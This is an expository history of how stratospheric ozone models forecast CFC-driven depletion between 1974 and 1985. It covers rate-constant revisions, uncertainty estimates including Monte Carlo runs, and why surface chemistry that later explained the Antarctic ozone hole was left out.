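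Cicerone, Walters and Liu (1983), in *Nonlinear Response of Stratospheric Ozone Column to Chlorine Injections*, describe a typical model from late in this period. It ran from 10 to 80 kilometres in 2-kilometre steps and tracked 32 substances, linked by about 80 reactions between molecules and 24 driven by light. They set the mixing coefficient K at 6,000 square centimetres per second at 20 kilometres and 130,000 at 40. The time a gas needs to mix over some distance is roughly the distance squared divided by K, so mixing over 10 kilometres takes about five years with the lower value and three months with the higher one.

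K represents the average effect of air motions such as rising in the tropics and sinking near the poles, and no instrument measures it. Cicerone and colleagues set their values of K so that the calculated profiles of methane, nitrous oxide and the two main CFCs would agree better with measurements. Hudson's panel never tuned the reaction rates to fit the atmosphere, but modellers did tune the mixing, typically using measurements from the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere.

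Cicerone and colleagues also simplified sunlight, calculating it for 30° latitude at the equinox, when day and night are equally long. Such a model has no polar night and no polar vortex, so even with a complete list of reactions it could not have forecast a loss confined to one pole in one season.

Night also complicates the averages. Oxygen atoms and many radicals nearly vanish after sunset. If two radicals exist only during a 12-hour day, multiplying their 24-hour average concentrations gives half the true average reaction rate. Cicerone and colleagues simulated a full day in detail, derived correction factors from it and used them in the long calculation. Other groups handled the problem differently, which was one reason models with identical rate constants disagreed.

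Finally, the equations need boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the top and bottom of the model. For a long-lived gas, the modeller can fix either its concentration at the bottom or the flux entering there. For example, Cicerone and colleagues fixed the concentration of methane and raised the flux of CFCs to represent higher emissions.

The choice between a fixed concentration and a fixed flux matters most for nitrous oxide, the main natural source of nitric oxide in the stratosphere. Chlorine thins the ozone, which changes how fast sunlight destroys nitrous oxide. With a fixed concentration, the model replaces whatever is lost, while with a fixed flux the amount of gas can change. Johnston and colleagues report a test in which the two choices gave nearly the same ozone loss for small additions of chlorine but substantially different losses for large ones.

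### The standard scenario

Forecasts could be compared only if they assumed the same emissions, so assessment panels usually held emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at a recent year's rate and had modellers run the calculation until the modelled atmosphere stopped changing. The resulting ozone loss is called the steady-state depletion.

This number applies to an atmosphere in which CFCs have reached their final concentrations, not to a particular date. Under constant emissions, CFCs would still be some way from those concentrations after 100 years. If emissions stayed at the 1980 rate, the upper stratosphere would eventually hold about 8 parts per billion of chlorine, compared with about 2.5 in 1980 and 1.3 without CFCs.

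The scenario also leaves out growth in the industry. For the 1985 assessment, modellers ran separate calculations in which methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide also increased. With CFC emissions constant or growing by 1.5% a year, the effect on column ozone was fairly small. With growth of 3% a year, the loss reached 10% after 70 years and was still increasing rapidly.

### The official forecasts

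The table lists the main published forecasts of steady-state depletion. The US National Academy of Sciences carries out its studies through the National Research Council.

| Year | Body | Emissions | Loss of column ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | Constant at the 1973 rate | 2–20%, best estimate about 7% |
| 1979 | National Research Council | Continued worldwide use | 16.5% |
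| 1981 | WMO | Constant | 5–9% |
| 1984 | National Research Council | Constant | 2–4% |
| 1985 | WMO | Constant at the 1980 rate | 5–8% in most one-dimensional models |

The 1976 values come from Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*. The 1979 value comes from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), which gives the earlier best estimate as 7.5%. The other values come from Johnston and colleagues. NASA's 1977 assessment falls between the first two rows. According to Hudson, it started from the Academy's 1976 report.

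Between 1976 and 1979, the forecast loss became both faster and larger. The 1976 report forecast a loss of 3.5% after 50 years. The 1979 panel forecast an eventual loss of 16.5%, half of it within 30 years. That half, about 8%, was more than the 1976 best estimate for the entire eventual loss.

Differences in the assumed emissions explain little of this. The 1985 assessment put 1980 emissions of the two gases at about 0.74 million tonnes, close to their 1972 production.

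### One calculation repeated for eleven years

A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California kept a more controlled record. About once a year from 1974, it calculated the steady-state effect of the same two disturbances: the release of CFCs at the 1974 rate, and a large fleet of supersonic aircraft releasing nitric oxide at about 20 kilometres. The group updated the rate constants each time, along with the mixing coefficient and boundary conditions where opinion about them had changed.

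| Year of calculation | Change in column ozone from CFCs | Change from aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | | −10% |
| 1975 | −14% | −10% |
| 1977 | −7% | |
| 1978 | | +4% |
| 1979 | −19% | |
| 1981 | −5% | −7% |
| 1984 | −4% | −12% |
| 1985 | −7% | −11% |

The CFC forecast changed by a factor of almost five, although the assumed emissions never changed. The aircraft forecast went from an ozone loss to a gain and back. After 1977 the two forecasts tended to move in opposite directions. Johnston and colleagues trace this pattern mainly to the reactions of the hydrogen radicals, OH and HO₂, and much less to rates in the chlorine and nitrogen cycles themselves.

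### Chlorine nitrate, 1976

The first large fall in predicted ozone depletion came before that pattern set in, when modellers added chlorine nitrate in 1976. Chlorine nitrate forms when ClO reacts with NO₂. The reaction stores chlorine in a form that doesn't destroy ozone, and it also removes NO₂, which destroys more ozone than any other substance in the middle of the natural stratosphere. Added chlorine therefore protects some ozone from NO₂ even as it destroys ozone directly.

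*Odd Nitrogen Processes* (Johnston, 1980) describes a model with 1976 chemistry in which extra chlorine slightly increased ozone between 15 and 27 kilometres and strongly reduced it between 28 and 45. Adding chlorine nitrate to the chemistry helped lower the Livermore forecast of ozone loss from 14% in 1975 to 7% in 1977.

The strength of this effect remained uncertain for years. In 1982 NASA's data panel still listed two possible rates for the formation of chlorine nitrate, which differed by about a factor of four under stratospheric conditions. Cicerone and colleagues found that, with the faster rate, a small amount of added chlorine could even increase column ozone slightly.

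### The faster HO₂ + NO rate, 1977

Howard and Evenson's new rate for HO₂ + NO pushed the forecast up again, because it put more OH into the models. OH frees chlorine from HCl, but it locks active nitrogen into nitric acid:

OH + NO₂ + M → HNO₃ + M

Raising the calculated OH therefore made CFCs look more harmful and aircraft exhaust less so.

Johnston reports that Rundel and colleagues changed only the chemistry in their model, from the 1976 version to the 1978 one, and kept the mathematics and physics fixed. The calculated ozone loss from a given amount of CFCs about doubled. Most of the increase came between 15 and 30 kilometres, where the slight gains calculated with the 1976 chemistry became losses. In 1979, the National Research Council estimated a loss of 16.5%.

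The same change turned the aircraft forecast from a loss of ozone into a small gain. Nitric oxide from the exhaust still destroyed ozone at high altitudes. Lower down, it diverted HO₂ and ClO from their own ozone-destroying cycles and took part in reactions with methane that make ozone, as in city smog. The forecast for the whole column was the small difference between these large gains and losses, so a moderate change in either could reverse its sign.

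Forecasts for nitrous oxide from fertilised soil were equally unstable. W. H. Duewer of the Livermore group used three sets of rates to calculate the effect of doubling nitrous oxide emissions. The 1976 set gave an 11% loss of column ozone, the March 1979 set gave a 0.5% gain, and the September 1979 set gave a 2% loss. The difference between the two 1979 results came mainly from a threefold cut in the rate at which sunlight was assumed to split nitric oxide in the upper stratosphere.

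Another uncertain rate affected OH in the same way. In 1974 laboratories disagreed by a factor of about ten on the speed of OH + HO₂, which removes both radicals. The rate tables listed both values, with a recommendation that modellers try each. The programme studying supersonic aircraft was rushing to meet a deadline set by Congress, and its modellers did not try both until after the programme had finished. They then found that the lower value left more OH in the stratosphere, which increased the forecast ozone loss from CFCs and reduced that from aircraft.

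### The slower removal of OH that proved too slow, 1980 to 1982

By 1979, measurements of the atmosphere already gave reason to doubt the highest forecasts. Wofsy and Logan, in *Recent Developments in Stratospheric Photochemistry*, an appendix to a 1982 National Research Council report, compared the models of that time with observations below 25 kilometres. The models had too little NO and NO₂, by a factor of two to five, and too much ClO, by a factor of more than ten. McConnell and Evans had pointed out in 1978 that too much OH in the models could explain all of these errors. Nobody could check this directly, because nobody had measured OH below 30 kilometres.

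The explanation works because the calculated ClO depends on the square of OH. Wofsy and Logan derive this from three balances:

1. OH frees chlorine atoms from HCl, and methane, along with a few other gases, turns them back into HCl. The concentration of chlorine atoms is therefore proportional to [OH].
2. Chlorine atoms react with ozone to make ClO, and at these altitudes nitric oxide is the main thing that turns ClO back into chlorine atoms. The concentration of ClO is therefore proportional to [Cl][O₃]/[NO].
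3. OH turns NO₂ into nitric acid, and sunlight slowly releases it. Since NO and NO₂ convert into each other quickly, [NO] is proportional to 1/[OH].

Combining them gives

[ClO] ∝ [OH] × [OH] = [OH]²

as long as the ozone, HCl, methane and nitric acid stay roughly the same. OH counts twice because it releases chlorine and also removes the nitric oxide that would otherwise keep ClO down.

New laboratory results then showed that OH disappears faster than modellers had assumed. Two groups found in 1981 that its reaction with nitric acid speeds up in the cold:

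OH + HNO₃ → H₂O + NO₃

In the formula that Cicerone and colleagues adopted, this reaction is about twice as fast at 220 K as at 298 K. In other experiments, peroxynitric acid (HNO₄), which is made from HO₂ and NO₂, appeared to form more readily and react faster with OH than previously thought, while sunlight might break it up more slowly. Each of these changes lowers the amount of hydrogen radicals.

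These reactions are all slow, but they matter because reactions such as OH + HNO₃ determine the total amount of hydrogen radicals (OH and HO₂) in the lower stratosphere. Faster reactions convert OH and HO₂ into each other within seconds, which sets their ratio but does not change the total. The combined supply lasts more than 500 seconds there.

With the new rates, calculated OH at 20 kilometres fell by a factor of about three. By the square law, ClO should fall by a factor of about nine, and Wofsy and Logan's full calculation gave a factor of nearly ten. NO and NO₂ roughly tripled. The models now agreed reasonably well with the measurements below 30 kilometres, although few groups had measured the nitrogen compounds at the same time and place. The forecast ozone loss from CFCs fell with ClO, and the Livermore figure dropped from 19% in 1979 to 5% in 1981.

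The aircraft forecast reversed for the second time, from an ozone gain to a loss. *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* (Johnston, 1981), presented at a symposium in January 1981, put the new loss at about 5%, slightly below the Livermore value later published for that year. Johnston also cited the 1979 models' large overestimate of nitric acid as a further warning, as they would overestimate it if they contained too much OH.

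This correction is good evidence for keeping laboratory and atmospheric data separate. Atmospheric measurements showed that something was wrong and suggested what it was, and independent experiments then found the faulty rates. The check worked because scientists had measured the relevant substances in the air their forecast covered.

### Loss at 40 kilometres and loss of the column

The forecast for 40 kilometres was far more stable. Cicerone and colleagues list a large loss near that altitude among the features that remained through every revision from 1974 to 1982. In the 1985 assessment, all the models predicted a steady-state loss there of 60–80% for emissions at the 1980 rate. The revised rates mainly affected the chemistry between 10 and 25 kilometres, while the loss at 40 kilometres depended on the well-established cycle of chlorine with oxygen atoms.

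A 60–80% loss at 40 kilometres is compatible with a 5–8% loss in the column, because little of the ozone is that high. The lower stratosphere also makes up for some of the loss, an effect modellers called self-healing. When ozone disappears above, more ultraviolet light gets through, splits more O₂ and produces new ozone lower down.

One Livermore calculation from 1985 shows the pattern. It assumed 15 parts per billion of chlorine, twice as much methane and 20% more nitrous oxide:

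| Altitude | Change in ozone |
|---|---|
| 40 km | −69% |
| 30 km | −11% |
| 20 km | +4% |
| Whole column | −8% |

Ozone at 20 kilometres was thus supposed to increase slightly. That is close to the altitude at which the Antarctic ozone hole forms.

Two-dimensional models, which represent latitude as well as altitude, predicted greater ozone losses toward the poles. For emissions at the 1980 rate, they put the average global loss at about 9%, with about 4% in the tropics, 9% at middle latitudes and 14% near the poles. The losses differed mainly because of how air moves. Near the poles in winter, ozone-depleted air sinks from 35 or 40 kilometres into the lower stratosphere, where there is too little sunlight to replace the lost ozone quickly. In the tropics, air rises, so the loss stays at high altitudes.

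These models placed the greatest loss near the poles because they moved chlorine's effects down from 40 kilometres. Their 14% figure was for a steady state in the distant future. The models contained no process that could destroy most of the ozone at 18 kilometres within a few weeks.

### Convergence or instability

Johnston defended this record in his 1981 talk. He accepted that the reversals might look like a "comedy of errors", but argued that they were a normal part of solving a complicated problem. Researchers had replaced guesses with measurements and corrected the measurements when they proved wrong. He expected firm predictions about nitrogen oxides within another ten years.

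The early history of the aircraft forecast partly supports him. In 1971 Park and London calculated an ozone loss of only 1.8% from the exhaust, because they used a value 10,000 times too large for a well-known rate constant. When Johnston corrected that value and adopted a recent one for another rate, the same calculation gave a loss of 49%. The first Livermore model, in 1972, gave a loss of 33%. The later swings between −12% and +4% are small by comparison.

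The numbers had also stabilized by the mid-1980s. Johnston and colleagues observed in the 1985 assessment that the Livermore calculations had not changed greatly for four years. They thought it reasonable to hope that the "omission of critical steps is now less likely".

Others put more weight on how much the forecasts changed. Jacobs reports that a British government study, published around the time of the 1979 American forecast, concluded that ozone depletion was too poorly understood for such estimates to mean much. Within two years, new reaction rates had cut the American figure by about half or more. The forecast had by then doubled and fallen again, so there was little reason to believe that the next value would last.

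Until 1982, every updated model had shown column ozone falling in proportion to the chlorine added, and this result had looked secure. Cicerone and colleagues then found that the first few parts per billion had little effect, but that the loss grew faster and faster as more chlorine was added. With about 9 parts per billion of chlorine, they calculated a loss of 6.7–9.0%. The models in the 1985 assessment did not reproduce the weak response at low chlorine, but several showed the loss increasing steeply once chlorine outnumbered the nitrogen compounds.

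Owens and Fisher, who worked at the CFC manufacturer DuPont, modeled ozone loss with chlorine at 18 parts per billion. Their model gave a loss of 4.5% if the stratosphere held 31 parts per billion of reactive nitrogen and 45% if it held 13, because only the larger amount of nitrogen could tie up most of the chlorine.

By 1984 the threat could easily seem minor. The National Research Council's estimate of 2–4% ozone loss was the lowest official figure yet, and it assumed that nothing else in the atmosphere would change. Methane and carbon dioxide were increasing, and both tended to raise column ozone in the models. When modellers for the 1985 assessment combined 8 parts per billion of chlorine with doubled methane and carbon dioxide and 20% more nitrous oxide, some one-dimensional models showed no loss of column ozone.

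The case for convergence was sound for the known gas reactions, because better measurements had removed large errors and the corrected models matched more of the observed atmosphere. But all the groups used the same recommended rates and much the same list of reactions, so neither the stability of their forecasts nor the agreement among them could reveal a process missing from the list. In his 2001 retrospective, Johnston reports that the Livermore model, which still included only gas-phase reactions, continued to predict an ozone loss of about 5% from CFCs until 1988, three years after the first report of the Antarctic ozone hole.

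## Estimating the forecast's uncertainty

Most official forecasts included an estimate of their error. Assessors built these estimates up from the individual rate constants, so the 1977 table of recommended rates gives an error for nearly every constant.

### Reliability factors

Hudson's panel expressed the error in each rate constant as a reliability factor. Dividing and multiplying the recommended value by this factor gives the limits between which the true value probably lies. For ClO + O, the recommended value at 230 K is 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹ and the factor is 1.26, so the limits are 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹. All the factors apply at 230 K, a typical stratospheric temperature, and account for extrapolation from experiments at higher temperatures.

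The panel set the factors by expert judgement, considering the precision of the measurements, the agreement between laboratories, each method's record on other reactions and whether the value made sense in theory. It scaled the factors to resemble one standard deviation, with odds of 5 to 3 that the true value lay inside the limits. Applying a factor twice gives wider limits, with odds of 19 to 1 (95%) that the true value lies inside them.

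The panel warned that these odds did not imply a normal distribution, or bell curve. Most reactions had too few sets of measurements to show how the errors were spread, and even the well-studied ones gave no clear evidence of one. If large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the true value will fall outside the stated 95% limits more than one time in twenty.

Some uncertainty factors were larger in one direction than the other. The panel had just accepted Howard and Evenson's much faster rate for HO₂ + NO, and it allowed a factor of 1.4 above the new value but 2.8 below it. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the recommended value to twice that value.

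### Passing the errors through a model

An error in a rate constant matters only as far as the forecast depends on that rate. To find out how far, modellers changed one rate constant at a time, reran the model and calculated a sensitivity:

r = Δ ln R / Δ ln k

R is the calculated ozone loss, k is the rate constant and ln is the natural logarithm. If r is 0.5, raising k by 10% raises the loss by about 5%, for example from 10% of the column to 10.5%. A negative r means that a faster reaction reduces the loss. Each reaction then contributes an error

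u = r ln f

where f is the factor by which its rate might be wrong. If the errors are independent, the combined factor for the forecast is

U = exp √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

The formula adds squares because independent errors partly cancel. The table shows the calculation for three reactions, using Hudson's sensitivities and 95% limits. For HO₂ + NO, f is an average of the upward and downward limits.

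| Reaction | r | f | u | u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClO + O | 0.643 | 1.58 | 0.296 | 0.088 |
| HO₂ + NO | 0.219 | 4.0 | 0.303 | 0.092 |
| OH + HCl | 0.307 | 1.26 | 0.071 | 0.005 |

The squares add up to 0.185, which gives a U of 1.54. If these were the only errors, a forecast of 16.5% would have a range of about 11% to 25%. The forecast is three times as sensitive to ClO + O as to HO₂ + NO, but chemists knew the rate of ClO + O much better, so the two reactions contribute almost equally to the uncertainty. Leaving out OH + HCl would lower U only to 1.53.

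Hudson's full calculation covered about 35 reactions and gave an uncertainty factor of 1.87 on the high side and 2.40 on the low side. It showed kineticists which measurements would narrow the forecast most. But it changed the rates one at a time, and in the model the effect of one rate can depend on the value of another.

### Varying all the rates at once

Stolarski and Douglass, in *Uncertainty Calculations and Their Relationship to the Problem of Early Detection*, observe that modellers usually used a single "best" value for each rate, although the measurements give a central value and a spread around it. A Monte Carlo calculation draws a random value for every rate constant from its full spread, runs the model with that set and records the ozone loss. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows the forecast's uncertainty, including the effects of any interactions between rates.

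Estimating the uncertainty took thousands of model runs, so the model had to be fast. Rundel, Butler and Stolarski (1978), in *Uncertainty propagation in a stratospheric model*, described one that calculated only the steady state and needed little computer time, but reproduced the results of more complex models reasonably well. Stolarski, Butler and Rundel (1978), in *Uncertainty propagation in a strospheric model*, used it for 2,000 runs, varying 55 reaction rates. They added 1 part per billion of chlorine to a background of 1.5. *Monte Carlo analysis of uncertainty propagation in a stratospheric model*, an account of the same study, put the two-standard-deviation limits at a factor of 2.86 above the central result and 3.23 below it. For a calculated ozone loss of 10%, those limits would be about 29% and 3%. Only about ten of the 55 rates contributed much to the uncertainty.

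Hudson reports a similar calculation with the reaction rates of July 1977. The central forecast was an ozone loss of 16.5%, with 95% limits of roughly 6% and 30%, a factor of 2.86 below the forecast and 1.8 above it. The upper factor was smaller because the calculated loss began to level off once it was large.

By 1985 the calculations had also shown that the recommended rates need not give a typical result. Johnston and colleagues describe 329 runs at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center with CFC emissions held at the then-current rate. The recommended rates gave an ozone loss of 5.0%, while the average over all the runs was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. The most common result was only 2–3%, but a long tail of runs with large losses pulled the average up. Quoting only the run with recommended rates would have hidden that tail.

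### Testing the ranges against later forecasts

Nobody can check these ranges against the ozone layer, because they describe the eventual result of constant emissions, and governments ended the emissions long before the atmosphere could reach that state. The ranges can still be compared with later forecasts. This is a weak test because the later forecasts could also be wrong, but if they fell outside a range within a few years, that range was probably too narrow.

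| Earlier range | Loss of column ozone | 1979 forecast (16.5%) | 1981 forecast (5–9%) | 1984 forecast (2–4%) | 1985 forecast (5–8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976, Academy's 95% range | 2–20% | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| January 1977, best estimates of nine modelling groups | 5–9% | outside | inside | outside | inside |
| July 1977, Monte Carlo 95% range | 6–30% | inside | mostly inside | outside | mostly inside |
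| 1979, two standard deviations, rate errors only | 10–28% | | outside | outside | outside |

The Academy's range, the oldest, did best, though partly by luck. According to Hudson, the Academy's estimate of the rate errors covered seven reactions and came to a factor of 2.4 in each direction. The Academy also allowed for errors in vertical mixing and for the possibility that the oceans absorb CFCs. The seven reactions did not include HO₂ + NO, which the 1977 revision made almost 60 times faster at stratospheric temperatures. With a sensitivity of about 0.2, that multiplies the forecast by 60^0.2, or about 2.3, and the models did roughly double their forecasts. The Academy's range happened to be wide enough to cover the change.

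The agreement among models in January 1977 was a much worse guide to the uncertainty. Eight of the nine groups reran their models in July with the new HO₂ + NO rate, and their results ranged from 10.8% to 16.5%, all above the old range. Hudson had cautioned against treating the spread among models as the full uncertainty. When only one laboratory had measured a rate, every group used that laboratory's value, so an error in it would shift all the models' results together.

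The National Research Council's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Halocarbons* (1979) contains two appendices on uncertainty but underestimated the errors in reaction rates. Johnston and colleagues report that it combined the uncertainties of 20 reactions into a two-standard-deviation factor of 1.72, which gives the 10–28% range in the table. Allowing for other errors, such as those in mixing, would widen that range. The 1979 calculation ignored uncertainty about how rates change with temperature. When the 1985 assessment included it, just nine reactions produced a *one*-standard-deviation factor of 1.84.

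The forecasts that missed the 1979 range all fell below it, mainly because new measurements had lowered the calculated OH. Cicerone's *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion* lists the changes responsible, including a faster rate for OH + HNO₃. In 1977 Hudson's panel had treated this rate as independent of temperature and given it 95% limits of about 26%, too narrow to cover the later doubling of the estimated rate at low temperatures.

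Even a correct error estimate for that rate would have widened the 1977 range only slightly, because the model's sensitivity to it was only −0.08. In the 1985 assessment the sensitivity was −0.53. Some of the difference comes from the 1985 scenario, which assumed much more chlorine, but the models had also changed. A sensitivity describes one model under one set of conditions, so adding a reaction or revising another rate can greatly increase an error's effect on the forecast.

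Peroxynitric acid (HNO₄), whose reactions also helped to lower the forecast, had no entry in the 1977 error calculation. Hudson's panel knew how it forms, but advised modellers to leave it out until chemists had measured how it breaks down. Cicerone was writing as a consultant to the National Research Council, and the council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) notes that the commissioned papers do not necessarily express its committees' views. He thought it would not be surprising if the estimates kept oscillating, and pointed out that nobody had yet positively detected HNO₄, chlorine nitrate or several other important compounds in the atmosphere.

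### Errors in the list of reactions

Parametric uncertainty concerns the values of quantities in a model, while structural uncertainty concerns whether the model contains the right processes. The reliability factors and Monte Carlo runs dealt with the parametric kind. Omitting HNO₄ was a structural error, but its effect happened to be small enough to fall within some of the published ranges.

The missing Antarctic chemistry was a structural error that no range of this type could cover. Leaving a reaction out of a model has the same effect as setting its rate constant to zero, and multiplying zero by a reliability factor still gives zero. The surface reactions therefore had a rate of zero in all 2,000 runs of 1978, and more runs would not have changed that. The three-body reaction of ClO with itself had no recommended rate, so it had no error to vary either.

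Widening the error ranges of the listed reactions would not have closed the gap. At 18 kilometres, with the concentrations used earlier, the cycle of ClO with oxygen atoms takes about 40 years to remove an amount equal to all the ozone. Its rate constant at that altitude is 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and would be about 10⁻¹⁰ if almost every collision led to a reaction. Even at that physical limit, which is well beyond the panel's 95% range, the cycle would take 16 years.

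Much more ClO would help explain the ozone hole, but the listed reactions could not build up a large store of it during the polar night, because they freed chlorine from HCl mainly through OH, which needs sunlight to form. Faster gas reactions would also have acted at other latitudes, so rates high enough to destroy most of the ozone over Antarctica in spring would have implied heavy losses elsewhere, which nobody had observed.

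One of the two-dimensional models in the 1985 assessment calculated that the ozone column at the pole had fallen by 2–3% since 1960. The British measurements showed losses of 5–30%, depending on the season. Johnston and colleagues thought that the recognised uncertainties might amount to as little as a factor of four, half of it from reaction rates and half from air motions. Multiplying the calculated 3% by four gives 12%, well short of the largest measured loss of 30%.

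They illustrated their uncertainty by saying that a loss of 7% calculated in 1985 might become 4% or 12% if recalculated in 1988. The Livermore model's figure of about 5% that year fell inside this range. The range was a good guide to the next gas-phase model's result, but ozone over Antarctica was already far lower than such models could account for.

Comparing the runs with atmospheric measurements could narrow the range of predictions without making it more reliable. In *Sensitivity of an atmospheric photochemistry model to chlorine perturbations*, Stolarski and Douglass (1986) note that modellers generally test a model against the present atmosphere before using it to predict a changed one. Johnston and colleagues report that the same two researchers applied such a test to the 329 Goddard runs and kept the 125 that matched measured amounts of NO, NO₂ and ClO at 25 kilometres. The average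 predicted ozone loss fell from 6.2% to 3.0%, and the standard deviation from 5.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

Checking the runs against measurements at 25 kilometres was a sensible way to reject bad combinations of rates, and the assessment recommended giving it top priority. But the 125 runs that remained all used the same list of reactions, and measurements at that height could not test chemistry that mattered mainly in the lower polar stratosphere. The forecast became more precise and more reassuring in the same year that the British team reported the ozone hole.

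Monte Carlo methods became useful for studying polar ozone loss once modellers knew which reactions to vary. In *Sensitivity of polar stratospheric ozone loss to uncertainties in chemical reaction kinetics*, Kawa, Stolarski and colleagues (2009) used them to estimate how errors in the reaction rates affect calculated losses in the Antarctic and Arctic vortices.

### What the assessments said about unknown chemistry

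The assessors knew that their ranges left out some sources of error. Hudson's 1977 report states that errors from missing reactions or from the model's approximations "are not quantitatively evaluable". In 1985 Johnston and colleagues distinguished errors in measured rates from errors due to chemistry that models omitted, either for lack of data or because nobody had thought of it yet. They concluded that the uncertainty from unknown species and reactions "cannot be quantified".

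Both quantified the structural uncertainties that they could describe. Hudson considered two processes that might remove CFC-11 from the air, uptake by the oceans and reactions with charged molecules. If each removed the gas with a lifetime of 70 years, together they would cut its eventual concentration by 60% and the forecast ozone loss by about 20%. Johnston and colleagues assigned an uncertainty factor of two to air motions and acknowledged that they had based it on expert judgement rather than a statistical method.

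The 1985 assessment could also name some of the chemistry it left out. One candidate was sodium from meteors, which might free chlorine from HCl near 40 kilometres. The other was a group of reactions on particles in the lower stratosphere, including

ClONO₂ + HCl → HNO₃ + Cl₂

This reaction turns both main chlorine reservoirs into nitric acid and molecular chlorine, which sunlight quickly splits into chlorine atoms. It later proved central to the Antarctic ozone loss. Johnston and colleagues knew that it was very slow in the gas phase and fast on the walls of laboratory apparatus, but they had too little data to include it in the forecast or in the error range.

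## Deciding which reactions to leave out: surface chemistry before 1985

When Molina and Rowland left surface reactions out of their 1974 calculation, they wrote that "essentially nothing is known" about how chlorine atoms, an active form of chlorine, might react with particles in the stratosphere. A chlorine atom that stuck to a particle would stop destroying ozone, so surfaces seemed more likely to reduce the forecast loss than to increase it. The surface reactions that turned out to matter most over Antarctica increase ozone loss, because they release chlorine from the reservoirs.

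### The 1977 screening argument

Hudson's panel considered the question three years later. It had hardly any reaction rates, because surface experiments were difficult and nobody knew the particles' surface properties well. It relied instead on a screening argument, which aims to show that a process is too slow or too rare to matter, so modellers can leave it out. The panel thought upper limits ruled out most of the suggested surface effects.

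The sulphate aerosol is a thin haze of droplets in the stratosphere. In *Stratospheric Chemistry*, a chapter of the WMO's 1985 assessment, Cox, DeMore and colleagues describe these as about 75% sulphuric acid by weight and the rest water. The droplets come from volcanic eruptions and from sulphur gases that oxidise in the air.

The panel first considered whether droplets might absorb chlorine and carry it out of the stratosphere. Wofsy had calculated from vapour pressures that droplets of HCl and water would not be stable there, and the panel thought the same was probably true of HCl in sulphuric acid. Aerosol samples supported this, as they contained little or no chloride. With one droplet of 0.3 micrometres' radius in each cubic centimetre, the droplets would together weigh about as much as the chlorine compounds in the surrounding air of the lower stratosphere, so if they had absorbed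 much of that chlorine, it would have made up a large share of their weight.

The panel then considered whether droplets might speed up reactions without absorbing much of anything. It estimated that a gas molecule collides with a droplet about 10⁻⁵ times per second, or roughly once a day. No surface reaction can run faster than the collisions, so this number is a ceiling. If a gas reaction with the same net effect ran much faster, modellers could ignore the surface. Hudson gives these comparisons:

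| Possible effect of the surface | Competing rate in the gas (per second) | Panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Turns chlorine atoms into HCl | 10⁻² | Cannot compete |
| Turns ClO into HCl | 10⁻⁶ | Could compete, but collisions almost never succeed |
| Destroys hydrogen peroxide | 10⁻⁶ | May matter if collisions often succeed |
| Turns chlorine nitrate into HOCl and nitric acid | 5 × 10⁻⁵ (splitting by sunlight) | May matter and needs measuring |

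The second row needed a further argument because the route from ClO to HCl in the gas is slow enough for a surface reaction to compete. ClO turns into a chlorine atom about once every 100 seconds, but only about one such atom in 10,000 then reacts with methane, forming HCl, rather than with ozone. The panel dismissed the surface reaction because ClO was known to survive 10,000 to 100,000 collisions with acidic surfaces like those of the droplets.

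The last row is the reaction of chlorine nitrate with water, called hydrolysis:

ClONO₂ + H₂O → HOCl + HNO₃

The panel thought that this reaction might occur in a large share of collisions. It expected the hypochlorous acid (HOCl) to matter little, because sunlight splits it in about a quarter of an hour, but thought the amount of nitric acid might be comparable to that formed from OH and NO₂. It therefore called for measurements of this reaction on surfaces, and of the similar reaction of dinitrogen pentoxide (N₂O₅) with water. Solomon lists both among the key surface reactions in the stratosphere, so the panel had identified two of the important reactions eight years before the report of the ozone hole.

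### Recalculating the collision frequency

The rate at which a gas molecule reacts on particles is

rate = γvA/4

Here γ is the reaction probability (the fraction of collisions that lead to reaction), v is the average speed of the gas molecules, and A is the surface area of all the particles in a cubic centimetre of air. The 4 appears because half of the molecules near a surface are moving away from it, and the others approach at half their full speed on average, since most arrive at an angle. The collision frequency is vA/4, which would be the reaction rate if every collision led to reaction.

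The speed depends on the temperature T and the mass of one mole of the gas, M:

v = √(8RT/πM)

where R is the gas constant. For chlorine nitrate at 220 K, v is about 2.2 × 10⁴ centimetres per second. A droplet with a radius of 0.3 micrometres has a surface of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ square centimetres. With one droplet per cubic centimetre, the collision frequency comes to 6 × 10⁻⁵ per second, six times the panel's figure. For HCl, which is lighter and faster, it is 10⁻⁴. The droplets would need a radius of only about 0.12 micrometres to give the panel's value for chlorine nitrate.

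The dismissals still hold after the correction. Chlorine atoms still react with methane about a hundred times faster than they could react on droplets, and nearly all ClO collisions with droplets still cause no reaction. But the correction strengthens the case for measuring how fast chlorine nitrate reacts on droplets. At the panel's value, surface reactions could remove it at most a fifth as fast as sunlight does, while at the corrected value they could match sunlight.

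Polar stratospheric clouds have more surface area than the haze. In a 1991 review, Rowland describes the particles that form at about −78 °C as roughly spherical and about 1 micrometre in size. The table compares the haze with a cloud containing one such particle per cubic centimetre, assuming a diameter of 1 micrometre.

| For chlorine nitrate | Sulphate aerosol, 220 K | Polar cloud, 190 K |
|---|---|---|
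| Radius of particles | 0.3 micrometres | 0.5 micrometres |
| Surface area, A (cm² per cm³ of air) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Collisions per second | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Average time to react if γ = 0.00001 | 50 years | 20 years |
| Average time to react if γ = 0.01 | 19 days | 7 days |

The particle density in the cloud is assumed, but satellite data give a similar surface area. According to Rowland, the clouds raise the optical depth of the Antarctic stratosphere, a measure of how much light its particles block, from about 0.001 to 0.01. Particles of this size block about twice as much light as their cross-section alone would, and a sphere's surface area is four times its cross-section. If the clouds fill the air between 12 and 25 kilometres, A is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, half the value in the table.

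An error of a factor of two or three in the surface area is small compared with the uncertainty in γ. Rowland recalls that γ was conventionally expected to be 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, too low for the conversion of HCl and chlorine nitrate to matter even in a cloud. Later experiments on ice gave values of 0.01 to 0.1, high enough to convert the chlorine within days.
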